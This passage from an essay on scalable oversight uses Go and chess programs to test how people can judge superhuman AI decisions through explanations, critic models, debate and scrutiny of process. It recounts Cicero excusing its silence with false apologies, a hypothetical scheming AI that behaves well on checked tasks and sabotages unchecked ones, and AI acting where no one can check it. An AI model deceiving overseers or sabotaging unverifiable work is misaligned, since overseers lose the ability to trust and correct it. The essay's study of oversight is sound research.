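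Researchers often explain a complicated system by training a simpler model to imitate it and then reading the simpler model's rules. Andrulis and colleagues, who wanted explanations in the terms of the expert's own field, think a superhuman strategy is unlikely to survive this simplification. A rule such as "play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line" is easy to read because it leaves out exceptions such as move 37.

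They see more promise in contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen strategy with another option. A commentator could have compared the positions AlphaGo predicted after the shoulder hit and after a conventional move. That would have made the disagreement more precise, but the commentator would still have had to decide which position was better.

### Programs that explain their moves

Language models can now play board games well and describe their reasons in English. Dharna and colleagues suggest that such explanations could speed up human learning from superhuman systems, and cite a Go program called LoGos. Ma, Li and colleagues, who developed LoGos, report in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) that it plays at about the level of a human professional. It therefore does not yet test whether people can follow a superhuman player.

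Ma and colleagues used KataGo to analyse 10 million positions and turned the results into written examples for a language model. They added 100,000 human commentaries, along with worked reasoning from mathematics and programming. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for accurately estimating the chance of winning. The reward did not depend on whether its explanations were true.

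The researchers then asked several top amateurs to judge the model's answers. These were the results:

| Explanation | Move was right | Move was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

The model chose the right move in 218 of 226 cases, but only 125 of its explanations were clearly correct. Some misused Go terms, and others used phrases like "establishing strong positional influence", which applies to so many opening moves that it explains little.

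An incorrect explanation was also a poor sign that the move was wrong. Only three of the 40 answers with an incorrect explanation (7.5%) had a wrong move, compared with 3.5% of all answers. An overseer who rejected every move with an incorrect explanation would have stopped 37 good moves to prevent three mistakes. A correct explanation was hardly more informative, because 3.2% of those answers still had a wrong move. These percentages are rough because the sample had only eight wrong moves.

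*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested one Go term, atari, more closely. A move puts an opponent's group of stones in atari if it leaves only one empty point next to the group, so that the group could be captured on the next turn. Anyone who knows the rules can check this by counting. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in where one stone was, so that the same move gave atari in one position but not in the other. By KataGo's estimate, a player's chance of winning after the move averaged 48% when it gave atari and less than 5% when it didn't.

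They gave these positions to a version of LoGos that they had trained further on Go terms and commentary. It described the move correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1%, it called the move atari both times.

The mistaken label was also associated with worse judgement. In the second position, the model seldom clearly preferred either this move or a much better one. When it did, it preferred the bad move 90.8% of the time if it had wrongly called the move atari, and 50% of the time if it had not. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the label caused the preference, and they tested only one model. But a judge who trusted the word "atari" would often have accepted a false reason for a very bad move.

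*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives a stronger example from chess. It describes QUEEN, which connects a language model to a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level but cannot explain its moves. The researchers first trained the connection with questions about where the pieces stood, what they could do, and how the position would look after several more moves. They then had the model analyse the positions after its best candidate moves and combine those analyses into an explanation of why one move was better than the others. Finally, they trained the model to produce such explanations directly.

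Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to a typical grandmaster's 2730 in fast online games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 in the same evaluation. QUEEN also gives the line of play it expects, which a reader can check on a board.

QUEEN's explanations were nearly as coherent as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but other language models did the grading. Bhaskar and colleagues use playing strength as a proxy for the accuracy of QUEEN's recommendations, and they use puzzles to test the lines of play it predicts. Even if a move is strong and its explanation is coherent, the explanation may not give the actual reason for the move. To find out whether QUEEN helps an overseer, researchers would have to show people good and bad moves with its explanations and measure whether they became better at telling the good moves from the bad.

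An overseer who relies on a system's account of itself has to notice what it leaves out, because even truthful statements can mislead. Cicero, the Meta program that Zijlstra helped develop, negotiates with other Diplomacy players in English and was supposed to send only messages that matched its plans. Zijlstra recalls, in an account collected by Dharna and colleagues, that when Cicero intended to betray someone, every honest message would have hurt its chances, so a filter rejected them all and the program said nothing. Later it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, and players usually believed the excuse.

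### Using a second AI as a critic

An overseer can also ask a different AI to look for problems, which is the basic idea of scalable oversight. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike gives the example of a language model that writes a large program. A person would struggle to find every bug in it. A second model can point to a line, name an input and claim the program will fail on it. The person then only has to run the program with that input to check the claim.

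This works because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Leike acknowledges that there are exceptions. For instance, signing your own name is easier than telling whether somebody else forged your signature.

He imagines people first training an assistant only on tasks they can judge unaided. They would then use it to judge harder tasks, such as writing a large program, and train a better assistant on those, which would help with tasks that are harder still. At each step, however, people would depend more on an assistant whose work they cannot check directly. A system might also learn to recognise when nobody can check a task properly, and act on those tasks without regard to what people want.

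A researcher can test whether a critic helps judges by planting a mistake. Leike describes taking a real answer and making a second version with a subtle flaw. Each judge sees only one version and tries to find the flaw, either alone or with the critic. If judges find more flaws with the critic, it is helping them. One weakness, raised by a member of his audience, is that the critic may notice that someone has tampered with the text without understanding what is wrong with it.

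In an early experiment of this kind, people who checked summaries using critiques from a language model found more flaws than people without the critiques. This held whether an AI or a person had written the summary, and whether or not someone had planted the flaw. Leike described the effect as fairly subtle at the time. He also mentions testing critics on questions that experts can answer, to see how close less expert people get to the experts with AI help. This test shows whether the help works, but only where trusted experts exist.

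The atari test is close to a planted-flaw test in a game, because shifting one stone turns a good move into a terrible one. The test also shows how a critic could make a judge less accurate. The model called the terrible move atari in nearly 60% of the pairs, so as a critic it would often have defended a move it should have criticized. A critic that counted the empty points next to the group would have done better. Chen and colleagues suggest combining language models with exact calculations of this kind.

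### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person judges which one argued better. If one system makes a claim too complicated for the judge, the other can attack the claim's weakest part, and they then argue only about that part. They keep narrowing the dispute this way until they reach a claim the judge can check. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that a false answer will always contain a flaw that an equally capable opponent can point out.

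A member of Leike's audience had already done something similar when physicists told him things about quantum gravity that he did not really understand. He got two of them to argue with each other.

Debate would work well against KataGo's ring blunder. One program could claim that the ring was safe, and its opponent could show the moves that surround it. The judge would not need to understand the 100 moves that led to the capture, because even a beginner would see the stones come off the board after the last one.

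Move 37 is harder to judge. Suppose one program defends the shoulder hit and the other prefers a quiet extension. They might agree on the next 20 moves after each choice and still disagree about whether Black's wall was worth more than White's territory, which is the question the commentators began with. The programs could play on until someone won, but the result might depend on a mistake 100 moves later, so they would have to play many games. The judge would then be relying on the results and learning little from the arguments.

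In an essay on getting AI to do alignment research, Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AIs debate it. Human string theorists might be in the same position if an AI produced superhuman string theory. He considers it an open question how far debate and splitting up tasks can go, but expects them to be much more useful for judging work at the level of the best human experts.

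### Judging the source as well as the decision

People who don't understand a decision can still ask where it came from. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can check its equations or look into who wrote it and how, and most people do some of both.

The commentators who called move 37 a mistake judged the output, while Yudkowsky judged the process when he argued that people should trust the stronger player. The earlier formula for an expert's objection combines both kinds of evidence. People estimate the machine's error rate from what they know about the process, and the expert's objection adds evidence about the particular move.

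People can get evidence about an AI from its behaviour on tasks they can check, or from studying what happens inside its network. Carlsmith thinks both become more important as people get worse at judging outputs. But a good record may not carry over to a new kind of task. For example, KataGo's record against ordinary players did not show that it was vulnerable to the ring attack.

An AI could also deliberately corrupt the evidence. If it wanted power and knew that people were testing it, it might behave well on every task they could check and sabotage only those they couldn't. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting such scheming an especially important part of judging the process.

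### In the minutes after the move

A Go player who watched the English broadcast recalls that the commentators first suspected an input error, then said they did not understand the move, then said it was known to be bad, and finally began to accept it. Admitting they did not understand was the most accurate of these reactions. They needed something that could help them judge the move within a few minutes.

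People could not have learned to judge the move through practice, because no public program was strong enough to learn from yet. An explanation from AlphaGo might have helped a little. If the broadcast had shown the program's chosen move and its estimated chance of winning, everyone watching would have known that Aja Huang had not misplaced the stone. But the estimate would not have shown that the move was good. Three days later, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after making the mistake that Hassabis blamed for its defeat.

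A second program as strong as KataGo would have helped most. It could have shown them at once that the move was at worst slightly weaker than the best one, and that several others were about as good. No such program was available in 2016. Another copy of AlphaGo would have been a poor substitute, because it would have evaluated the position in the same way and repeated any mistake.

When AlphaGo played move 37, its earlier wins were already evidence that its process for choosing moves worked well. They were reason enough for the commentators to be less sure of their objection, but they did not explain the move's purpose. Even the DeepMind employees in London had to guess at AlphaGo's plan. The commentators could also wait for the result, which was certain to come that day.

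### When no result arrives

For many decisions, no final result shows whether they were right. Leike doubts that anyone has a good system for deciding which economic policy is best. Carlsmith puts philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political arguments in a similar group. Proofs and experiments settle many scientific questions, but on these questions people can only think, argue and reach a view that they cannot check against a known answer. Experts in such fields often disagree for generations, which suggests that their judgement is a weak test of an AI's work.

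Learning from an AI becomes risky when there is no clear test of whether its decisions are good. Shin and colleagues could use KataGo to measure improvement in human play because its wins show that it is strong. If economists trained with an AI and came to agree with it more often, nobody could tell whether their judgment had improved or they had adopted its errors. Relying on the AI's explanations is no safer, since a reader can judge whether an argument is coherent without knowing whether it is right. In a debate, the judge might reward the more persuasive side even if it is wrong.

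Carlsmith hopes to approach these questions indirectly. Researchers would first use AI for work that experiments can check, including many experiments on oversight itself. They would then apply the oversight methods that worked best to questions without clear answers. This relies on the methods working as well on those questions, which is difficult to confirm without clear answers to check the results against.

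Researchers can partly check a critic by planting mistakes. For example, they can make one version of an economic plan clearly worse, perhaps by counting the same tax revenue twice, and see whether the critic helps people notice. They don't need to know the best policy to do this. But they can plant only mistakes that they understand, so a critic might find every planted mistake and still miss an error that no economist would recognise.
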